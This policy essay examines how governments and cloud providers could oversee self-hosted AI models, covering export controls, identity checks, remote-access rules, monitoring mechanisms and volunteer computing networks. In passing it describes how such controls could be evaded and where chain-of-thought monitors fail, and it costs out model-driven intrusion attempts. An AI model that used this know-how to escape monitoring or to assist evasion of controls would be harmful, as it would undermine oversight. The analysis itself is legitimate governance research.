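Emailing weights from California to a colleague in Singapore is an export, and so is letting her download them from a server in California. BIS also controls reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and transfers, which change who has an item or what it is used for within a foreign country. Releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export too, known as a deemed export. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former White House and State Department official Chris McGuire explains that the Biden administration mostly exempted emerging technologies from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

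All these rules govern transfers. Someone who downloads a model in Ohio and runs it at home sends the weights to nobody, so she exports nothing. Export law can even favour self-hosting. An engineer who types a controlled design into a chatbot hosted in China may be exporting the design, but if she runs the same model on her own computer, the design stays there. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that American companies handling controlled technology can risk a violation through the way they use a Chinese model.

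Hosted models are harder to classify because only prompts and responses cross the border, while the weights stay on the operator's machines. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

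The main exception is that US export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that is already "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is usually enough. A licence could hardly keep foreigners from reading what is already public, and a rule against publishing would also raise free-speech problems. The exception covers weights that anyone can download and share, but not weights sent in confidence to a few testers. A developer who releases a model's weights publicly therefore removes them from export control while making them available in every country.

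### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule expanded the existing controls on chips and created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, including an ally. Officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security.

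BIS was worried about theft and diversion of model weights. It considered the weights valuable because a model's architecture and code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. It wanted to require licences worldwide because of reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control initially applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also covered some weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, and included an exception for certain companies depending on where they were headquartered.

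The rule excluded open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the exclusion and BIS's reason for it, that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. The exclusion is consistent with a rule against theft, since open weights are already free to download, though the essay describes it as paradoxical that the government guarded closed weights so carefully while leaving most open development alone. The exclusion also means that the rule could do little about misuse of open models.

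BIS could have required a licence for open weights as well. Just Security argues that developers would then have had to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. Such checks would also do little about misuse inside the United States, because a domestic download is not an export.

Even without the exclusion, the rule would not have covered the models people run at home. Its threshold was ten times the European one, which those models already tend to fall below.

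The bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* did not focus on rented servers either. It included a warning sign for cloud providers, but this described customers who were headquartered outside a list of favoured countries and wanted help training a model in the 4E091 category. A customer who rented a chip to run a finished open model would not have matched that description.

The controls on chips might have affected some home users abroad. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Nvidia's vice president Ned Finkle complained that they covered technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". Nvidia had an interest in selling those chips. If Finkle was right, some people would have found it harder to buy a card, but those who already owned one could still have run whatever they liked on it.

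The control on weights could have affected self-hosting indirectly. If a thief copied a closed model from a badly protected foreign data centre and published it, anyone with enough hardware could run it. BIS might have made such a leak less likely by demanding better security abroad.

Nobody can know how well this would have worked, because exporters never had to comply. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained formally in force for another year and a half. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 BIS released a new rule rescinding it, effective on publication three days later. Most of the new rule concerns companies from China and certain other countries using chips in foreign data centres.

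The Trump administration also spoke out against controls on open weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, recalled that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models". Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) read his remarks as US opposition to export controls on such models.

### How Commerce took two closed models offline

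Ten months later, the same administration used export law to take two closed models offline worldwide. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence without first issuing a general rule. According to ChinaTalk, officials apparently acted because they were concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, after a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

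The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including those inside the United States, could have access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

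The order's legal basis is debatable. Anthropic's customers received the model's answers, not its weights, and by the reasoning BIS had applied to cloud computing, that would not have been an export of the model. But the order worked because Anthropic controlled every copy its customers used.

Suppose Commerce had sent the same letter to a company that had already published its weights. The company could close its hosted endpoint and delete its download page, but other hosts would keep serving the model until they received letters of their own, and hosts abroad might ignore those letters. Private copies would keep working, as they would under the AI Kill Switch Act, and their users could run them without exporting anything. The order would also face a legal obstacle, because published weights generally fall outside the export rules.

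Lawfare notes that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the order. The American government could restrict the more capable closed models within hours, but it had no comparable way to withdraw GLM-5.2 from people who had downloaded it.

The shutdown may have encouraged self-hosting. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the outage at 18 days and argues that it helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models. This is plausible, since a company that loses access to a model without warning has good reason to want a copy that nobody can withdraw. But Chinese models were already spreading quickly, so it is hard to tell how much the order helped them.

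An export order would work best before a developer publishes a model's weights, while it still holds all the copies and can comply by not releasing them. China's proposed controls would apply at that stage.

### China's draft controls

In July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to Reuters reporting described by CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington. On 16 October the ministry published Announcement 48, a draft written jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of export prohibitions and restrictions. ChinaTalk (2026), working from the Chinese text, counts 14 that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a licence.

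One restriction in the draft would cover the core technology of large AI models, including weights, important intermediate versions from training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for faster training or inference. The draft would apply to any model that passes at least one of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models that passed it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | None known; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Misses capable models trained with less compute |
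| At least 2 trillion weights | Four released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 | A developer can build a slightly smaller model |
| Among the world's top ten in public evaluations | Unclear, but potentially many | Rankings disagree, and the draft names no ranking body |

A model has to pass only one of the three tests for the draft to apply. If it had to pass all three, the draft would apply to no known Chinese model. ChinaTalk explains that a size test suits Chinese companies better than a training-compute test, because they have fewer chips and often build very large mixture-of-experts models, which take less compute to train than their size suggests.

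The size test applies mainly to models that private users would have to run on rented hardware. At 4 bits each, 2 trillion weights need about 1.1 TB, almost all the memory of a server with eight H200s. Models that fit on a laptop or gaming card are far smaller, so the draft would cover them only through the rankings. Those rankings can be based on specialised abilities, training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives worldwide, as well as overall performance, so a small model that is unusually good at one task might need a licence.

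The ministry has said that the restriction doesn't cover technology already public through open weights or published research, so people can keep downloading and running K3 even though it exceeds the size threshold. ChinaTalk points out that this also gives companies a reason to publish their next large models before the rule becomes final, which could speed up the releases the ministry wants to examine.

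The consultation closed on 15 November, but part of the announcement took effect on publication. Until the revised list comes into force, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including those already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. Registration lets the ministry see what companies are sending abroad before it decides what to license.

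It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website counts as an export. The announcement requires a company to register when it sells or licenses a technology abroad or puts it under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. A public download has no named buyer, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Companies have to judge this for themselves, and a cautious one may hold back a model rather than risk a wrong guess.

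Moving the company abroad might not help either. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the draft, a similar takeover would need an export licence.

Observers disagree about how far China means to restrict open weights. CNAS sees the draft as a possible shift away from the country's long support for them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop releases but is not stopping them now. The draft fits her reading better, because officials can grant licences and the restriction does not apply to models that are already public. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* also notes that President Xi Jinping restated his commitment to open-source AI in July. But once a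 licence is required, officials can block a single release without announcing a change of policy.

If Chinese officials often refused licences, this could greatly affect self-hosting, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models. The officials would have to restrict publication inside China too, since anyone who could download a model in Shanghai could upload it elsewhere. American and European developers could still publish comparable models, and the controls would not bind people abroad who already have a copy.

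### Barring Chinese models from the United States

American politicians have mostly worried about Chinese models entering the US. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that other officials suggested export controls and further restrictions on Chinese open models. In November, House lawmakers urged a ban on Chinese models in US systems.

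Export controls are poorly suited to stopping Americans from using Chinese models, because an American who downloads one is importing it. Sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its hosted service, but it is less clear how they would stop someone from copying a free file from another user. A ban would therefore depend on rules for the organisations through which Americans get or use the models.

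| Who | What a ban could require | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies and contractors | Keep the models out of government work | Use outside government work |
| American hosts of the models | Close their hosted endpoints | Endpoints abroad and private copies |
| Cloud providers that rent out servers | Forbid the models in their terms of service | Customers who ignore the terms, since the provider doesn't handle their questions |
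| American download sites | Delete the files | Existing copies, foreign sites and altered versions |
| Companies that run the models internally | Stop using them and certify this to the government | Companies that lie or don't know what their software contains |
| People at home | Stop using them | Almost everyone, unless the police search their computers |

A ban is easiest to enforce in government contracts, because an agency can demand records and withhold payment. Hosts advertise the models they offer, so officials can see whether they have complied. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the better point of control. Khawam similarly thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Stopping one person who has downloaded a model doesn't restrict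 anyone else's access, and a government would have to find such people one at a time.

Companies that run models privately fall between these cases. Large ones have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report a breach, so many would probably comply even if inspections were rare. Deciding what counts as a Chinese model is harder. Alibaba's Qwen family is the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review, and Anysphere's model derives from one of Moonshot's. If the ban covered such derivatives, it would affect many American products whose users may not know where the weights came from. If it didn't, a company could evade it by slightly fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

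How much a ban would achieve depends on its purpose. Keeping Chinese models out of government work could protect agencies from hidden flaws, even if everyone else kept using the models. A ban would be less effective as punishment for distillation, because a developer earns nothing directly from a free download. It would do least to prevent misuse, because criminals would ignore it.

A ban wouldn't prevent China from using models for military purposes either. Anthropic argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether American businesses use Chinese models, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military.

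Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but wants their developers, like all AI developers, to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That duty would address misuse more directly, because it would apply before anyone could download the weights. An American law could impose it on OpenAI or Meta but, like the EU's AI Act, would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that does no business where the law applies.

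A ban that applied only to American hosts could also make some use harder to monitor. Customers of a large model such as K3 would mostly have to choose another model or rent expensive servers themselves. Customers of a small model could download it and run it at home, where no host could log or refuse their requests.

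## What can a cloud provider see and refuse?

Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 privately but owns no data-centre chips has to rent them. The cloud provider is then the only company that deals with that person. The provider knows a good deal about who the customer is and how much computing they buy, but normally nothing about what they ask the model.

### What each kind of provider sees

The operator of a hosted endpoint receives every prompt as text, because its software has to pass the text to the model. The operator can therefore refuse one request and answer the next from the same customer. Some operators delete prompts as soon as the model has answered. They can still filter requests as they arrive, but they have no stored prompts to search if the police ask about an attack a month later.

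Several companies may handle the same request. When OpenRouter passes a question to a host, the host reads the question, but its customer is OpenRouter, which knows whose account the question came from. The host may rent its chips from a larger cloud company, which sees only that the chips are busy. Tracing a harmful answer to a person can therefore require records from two or three companies.

A customer who rents a whole server connects to it over an encrypted link and installs the model and the software to run it. The provider still controls the software that divides its physical machines among customers, so it could in principle copy a rented machine's memory. Providers rarely want to do this, because their customers include banks, hospitals and competitors who pay for confidentiality.

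| Information | Hosted endpoint | Ordinary rented server | Rented server with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name, payment method, internet address | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Power use, volume and timing of traffic | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Which model is running | Visible | Hidden unless the provider inspects the machine | Hidden |
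| Prompts and answers | Visible | Hidden unless the provider inspects the machine | Hidden |

A cloud provider can sometimes guess from network traffic which model a customer is installing. If a newly rented server downloads 1.56 TB from Hugging Face, the provider can see the source and the amount, and might guess that the model is K3. But the download could also be a large dataset, and a customer can upload the model files from somewhere else.

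The provider of a rented server can refuse to open an account, limit how many chips a new customer may rent, or switch the machine off, but it can't block individual questions sent to a model running on it. If the provider suspects abuse, it has to choose between asking the customer for an explanation, inspecting the machine, and shutting down everything the customer runs there, which could include a company's website.

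### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing prevents the provider from inspecting the machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory with keys that never leave the chip. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support it.

When the rented machine starts, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result, producing an attestation. The customer checks the signature, then sends the encrypted weights and prompts. Only the protected area can decrypt them, so a provider that copies the memory gets unreadable data. Researchers have sometimes broken these protections, but a provider would have to attack its own product to use their methods.

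A hospital has good reason to want this protection for patient records, but a criminal can buy the same service. The provider still sees the account, the bill, the number of chips and the amount of traffic, so rules based on those facts would work as well as before.

### Telling training from inference

A provider may be able to tell what kind of work its chips are doing without looking at the content. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute for a short time, exchange their results, and repeat this for weeks. The provider sees heavy traffic between the chips, little traffic to the outside world, and power use that rises and falls regularly. In a commercial inference service, by contrast, requests arrive from many places, demand varies with the time of day, and the servers can work independently.

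*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud providers can tell whether a large job is training or inference, and how much computation it has used, mostly from information they already have. This is plausible for the largest jobs, which are the ones that training rules cover.

Smaller jobs are harder to classify. A company that has a model summarise ten million documents overnight keeps its chips steadily busy and sends little data out, much as a training run does. Fine-tuning on one server can look the same. Some training also includes a lot of inference, because the developer has the model write answers, scores them and adjusts the weights accordingly. To mislead the provider, a customer could add pauses or meaningless traffic, although this would waste chip time the customer is paying for.

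Even a correct classification is of little use against misuse of a finished model, because harmful and harmless inference look the same from outside.

### The case for making providers intermediaries

Regulators often work through intermediaries. Banks, for example, have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar arrangement for cloud computing in 2023. According to Ansari's summary, they argued that the US government should require providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) schemes for advanced AI development.

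Renting out chips suits compute governance better than selling them, because the provider can still cut the customer off. It can also rent a customer a hundred chips but refuse to rent them ten thousand.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes four roles for cloud providers. They would secure their infrastructure against theft and attack, keep records of who uses how much computing, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules by cutting off those who break them. Record-keeping and enforcement still work well when someone runs a model on a rented server, but verification works badly because providers can identify the kind of work without learning its purpose.

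In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those on free trials, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule would have applied to rented servers of any size, and providers would have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign. It would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

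The department had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the duty to report training runs. The identity checks did not lose their legal basis this way, because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. They would have given investigators the names of many foreigners who run models on rented servers, but providers would not have had to verify the identity of Americans.

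### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets large customers with links to certain countries. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served this demand. The stated purpose of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on such chips.

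Section 744.24, a new section of the export regulations, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from the listed countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 TPP, so 758 H200s exceed the threshold, as do 223 of the newer B300s.

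BIS counts the computing power made available regardless of how the customer uses it, so the data centre doesn't have to tell training from inference. The one exception is for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as an online shop's recommendations. As WilmerHale points out, the exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so language models don't qualify.

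A company could try to stay below the trigger by renting 400 chips in each of two buildings. BIS therefore counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if only a digital network connects them. This rule works well against training, because chips training a model have to exchange results. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a customer can run one copy in each of ten unconnected data centres, and no single operator would see the total.

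The trigger applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. National Law Review (2026) adds that the control covers access through an intermediary, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a reseller.

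The control may also affect some hosted endpoints. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence when a customer uses the computing power to train or supply models for these companies. A Singaporean firm with no Chinese owner could therefore fall under the rule if it rents a thousand chips and serves an open model mostly to Chinese businesses.

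BIS expects a supplier to obtain a foreign data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The supplier can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS had already used customer checks more narrowly in a January 2026 Federal Register rule, which made it a licence condition for certain chip exports to China that the recipient screen out unauthorised remote users.

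A data centre operator that begins providing computing power above the trigger to covered companies after its chips are delivered needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Operators that were already providing it have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that don't "may face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

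National Law Review concludes that the text of section 744.24 doesn't cover computing rented from an American data centre, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. The section would not apply to a Chinese company that rents servers in Virginia, or to anyone who rents them to run a model privately.

### Sixteen chips and a threshold of 758

The user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s had about 253,000 TPP, or 2% of the trigger. The next table compares some of the hardware estimates from earlier sections with the trigger, assuming that a covered company rents the chips abroad.

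| Rented hardware | What it can do | Aggregate TPP | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | A 100-million-token intrusion attempt in 22 hours | 15,832 | 0.1% |
| Sixteen H200s | Run a private copy of K3 | 253,312 | 2% |
| Two dozen H100s | Process 36 billion tokens in two weeks | 379,968 | 3% |
| 9,300 H100s | Process a trillion tokens a day | 147 million | About 1,200% |

A covered company could run 47 private copies of K3 on H200s in one data centre without triggering the rule. With 757 H100s, the most it could rent there without triggering it, the company could make about 800 intrusion attempts a day, using 100 million tokens each. This assumes, as before, 40 billion active weights and 10% of peak speed.

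The limit would still allow some training. At 30% of peak speed, 757 H100s could do as much computation in six months as DeepSeek-R1's training took. Training a leading model now takes far more computation than that, so the limit would still slow down a company trying to compete at the frontier.

The trigger appears to apply to all of a data centre's covered customers together, so forty-eight small Chinese firms renting sixteen H200s each would take the data centre past it. An operator might respond by refusing small Chinese customers or splitting them among unconnected sites. The rule could therefore affect a customer who rents very little, but only because of where the customer's company is based, since a British fraudster renting the same sixteen chips would add nothing to the total.

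### Does Commerce have the authority?

The dispute over the rule's legal basis is about whether BIS is regulating chips or a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was none of these. BIS had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the law to remote use through the cloud, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without such a change in the law.

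BIS can answer that it attaches the conditions to hardware already subject to American controls. It interprets a change in a chip's use from permitted to prohibited as a "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations have long covered. This reasoning seems strongest when a supplier sells chips knowing what the buyer will do with them. It is weaker for an operator that bought its chips years ago and merely accepts a new customer. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition a licence under the 90-day provision would lift.

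BIS also says that some of these arrangements were already illegal. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS now interprets the rule to cover a data centre in a third country if such a company uses more than half of its computing power, and it asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks this as the discovery of a prohibition that nobody had noticed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments significant but contestable.

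The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed. If a court later decides that BIS can't regulate rented computing, that decision would also be an obstacle to using export law for a rule with a much lower threshold.

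### What a lower threshold would cost and catch

If a government wanted cloud providers to identify everyone who rents enough hardware to run a dangerous open model, it would have to decide how much rented hardware triggers the requirement.

| Checks begin at | Who would have to identify themselves | Who would stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | Large hosts and AI developers | Someone running a private copy of K3 |
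| 250,000 TPP | Someone running K3 on sixteen H200s | Someone running gpt-oss-120b on one chip |
| 15,000 TPP | Nearly everyone who rents an H100 | Many people who rent gaming cards |

At 250,000 TPP, the cost of checking who owns a customer would be modest. Renting enough hardware to run K3 costs about $1,500 a day at Hyperstack's price for spare capacity. If checking a small company's ownership took $200 of staff time, it would add 13% to the first day's bill and much less to a month's. A customer couldn't easily avoid the check by renting half the chips from each of two providers, because the chips holding a model exchange data for every token and need a fast connection.

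At a threshold of 15,000 TPP, the provider would have to check students, hobbyists and small businesses who rent one chip for an afternoon. An automated check of an identity document might cost $5, which is more than a tenth of the $44 it costs to rent a chip for a 22-hour intrusion at $2 an hour. The number of people checked matters more than the money, because almost all of them would be doing ordinary work and the provider would have to store copies of their documents, which thieves might steal.

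These costs are illustrative, and what the checks would catch is even less certain. A cloud provider could compare a new customer's name with a sanctions list, as a bank can. But a first-time fraudster wouldn't be on any list, and an identity document doesn't show what the customer plans to do.

Identity checks would help more after an attack. If the attack came from the rented server, the victim's logs contain the server's internet address, and the provider can look up who was using that address at the time. The risk of being identified would deter some people. But a careful attacker would run the model on one machine and send the attack through another, so the logs would contain the address of a machine that never ran the model.

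Attackers also have ways to avoid giving their real names:

- A reseller rents servers in bulk and rents them out again in smaller amounts. The original provider knows only the reseller, so the law would have to make resellers carry out checks as well, including those abroad.
- Some marketplaces let people rent out spare graphics cards to strangers. The marketplace handles the payment and could check the customer, but the owners of the cards are often private individuals who couldn't do it themselves.
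- A stolen account has already passed the check. The activity of the key thieves whom Amazon caught, for example, would have appeared under their victims' names.
- A provider in another country may not ask. Unless the main cloud countries adopted similar rules, anyone refused at home could rent abroad over the internet.

More careful identity checks would probably help least with stolen accounts, because the identity is genuine. Providers can look for changes in behaviour instead. If a bakery's account suddenly rents sixteen H200s, the provider should phone the bakery, whatever software is running on them, because the bakery would want to know about the rental too.

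Checking customers who rent several data-centre chips at once seems worth considering, because it would cost little compared with the rental bill and would cover private copies of the largest open models. The case for checking everyone who rents a single chip is much weaker, because an attacker could use someone else's account, or buy a gaming card and run a smaller model at home.

### Why controls on hosted inference stop at the host

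Hosted endpoints allow far more precise control than rented servers. Ansari's review of September 2026 covers twenty mechanisms and sorts them by purpose into monitoring (finding out what is happening), verification (proving that a provider's account of it is true) and enforcement (stopping what isn't allowed). Each has one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology |
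| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion |
| Requires research and development | Key components are missing, and may take five to ten years |
| Speculative | The idea exists only in academic work |

The fifteen mechanisms with a commercial basis have the top rating. The rating applies to the technology and doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the mechanism. For example, a filter that a company built to enforce its own usage policy might qualify even if no outsider had tested how often it fails.

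The ratings also depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater independently assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms, gave the same rating for five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The reported agreement score is 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but it falls to 0.53 with a method that gives no credit for near misses. Ansari warns against reading much into such a small sample.

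Ansari then considers who might try to defeat each mechanism: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the end user, or someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it, each at three levels of skill. The favourable ratings hold only when the deploying company cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the mechanisms that developers build into the model, but those on the host's platform can survive it.

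The ratings, which rest on evidence from commercial providers, can't be applied to local use because they hold only if the deployer cooperates. A host can gain from keeping abusers out, but a home user is also the deployer, so any mechanism that relies on the deployer to restrain the user fails if that person wants to misuse the model.

Chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the twenty mechanisms, depends on who runs the model. A second program reads the model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. A host can run this program on every request and withhold the answer if it finds any. On a rented server, the customer decides whether to install the program, and the provider can't tell whether it is running without inspecting the machine. On a home computer, only the user can read the reasoning.

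## Do networks of volunteer computers escape oversight?

Someone whose computer can't hold a large model can borrow memory from other people instead of renting it. If ten strangers each hold a tenth of the model, none of them needs expensive hardware and no cloud provider checks the user's identity. The public networks that work this way have so far been slow, and outsiders can see much of what happens in them, even though there seems to be nobody for regulators to regulate.

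### How Petals splits a model

A language model processes text in layers, each taking lists of numbers from the layer before it. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) splits these layers among computers connected over the internet. Its main example is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights in 70 layers. At 8 bits per weight, BLOOM fits on 22 machines with 8 GB of graphics memory each.

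A request takes four steps:

1. The user's program, called the client, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. It needs less than 3% of BLOOM's weights for this.
2. The client looks up which machines hold which layers, in a directory that the participants maintain jointly, and picks the chain it expects to be fastest.
3. The first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the next, and so on to the end of the chain.
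4. The client turns the final result into one token, then sends that token through the chain to get the next one.

Volunteers can switch off their computers at any moment. Each machine keeps a cache of the conversation for the model layers it runs, and this cache disappears when the machine leaves. The client therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine. If one leaves, the client finds another with the same layers and sends it the copy, so the new machine repeats only the lost work.

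In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) tested Petals on a smaller version of BLOOM by making one in every hundred transfers fail. With 1,024 tokens of text, Petals slowed from 10.7 tokens a second to 2.2. A system that restarted after each failure didn't finish within an hour.

They also compared the full model with offloading, in which one user keeps the weights in ordinary memory and copies them to the graphics card for every token.

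| How the user runs BLOOM | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|
| Three data-centre chips in one server | 2.46 |
| Petals on 12 simulated machines, network delay under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| Petals on the same machines, delay of 100 ms there and back | 0.57 |
| Petals on 14 real machines in Europe and North America | 0.83 |
| Offloading, best possible | 0.18 |
| Offloading, as measured | 0.05 |

Petals was over four times as fast as the best possible offloading. But when the client sent 64 texts through the model at once, the 14 machines processed 179 tokens a second, only slightly more than the 170 that the best possible offloading would have processed.

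Volunteer networks also compare less favourably with offloading today, because mixture-of-experts models use only a small share of their weights for each token, whereas BLOOM uses all of them. Offloading gpt-oss-120b at 4 bits requires copying at most about 2.8 GB per token. At the transfer speed that Borzunov and colleagues assumed, one computer could in principle produce 11 tokens a second on its own.

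### Why distance limits speed

The client can't start on a new token until the previous one has passed through the whole chain. If the machines' own computing time is negligible, the speed for one user is at most:

tokens per second = 1 ÷ (number of stages × delay per hop)

With ten stages and 50 ms per hop, each token takes half a second, so one user gets at most two tokens a second. A faster connection hardly helps, because each machine sends the next only about 14 KB per token for BLOOM, which takes about a millisecond at 100 megabits a second. Most of the delay comes from distance and routing. Light takes about 28 ms to travel through optical fibre from London to New York, so delay will remain a problem for chains that span continents. Ten machines in the same city, with 5 ms per hop, could reach 20 tokens a second.

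The chain can serve many people at once, because a machine that has passed on one user's token can start on another's. Suppose each of the ten machines needs 10 ms of computing per token. Each token then takes 600 ms to pass through the chain, but a new one can enter every 10 ms. Sixty users would each get 1.7 tokens a second, for a total of 100.

A single user can partly get around the limit by running a small model on their own computer to guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. This made Block's *Mesh LLM*, a program for pooling graphics cards, 38% faster on programming tasks. The gain could be larger on a slow chain of computers, where most of the time is spent waiting.

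At two tokens a second, a reasoning model takes almost three hours to produce 20,000 tokens. This speed is too slow for spoken conversation and makes most work with AI agents impractical, since each step depends on the last. A chain of volunteer computers is better suited to work that divides into many independent pieces, such as translating documents or writing fraudulent messages. But a smaller model that fits on each volunteer's machine would often do such work without being split across machines.

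Volunteer networks are slowest with the largest models. Kimi K3's weights would fill about sixty of the best gaming cards, if each card held 26 GB and the layers divided evenly. If each hop between cards took 50 ms, each token would take three seconds and a 20,000-token output would take almost 17 hours. One home computer reading K3 from its own disk would need about 41 hours for the same output. Sixteen rented H200s would finish it in 20 minutes for about $21, at a spot price of $64 an hour for all sixteen.

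### What came after Petals

Petals worked for outsiders as well as its developers. The programmer Willison tried it in January 2023 from a free online notebook and found that it ran as advertised. SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* reports that more than 10,000 people have bookmarked the project on GitHub, but bookmarks don't show how many machines are running it. The last change to the Petals code was in September 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

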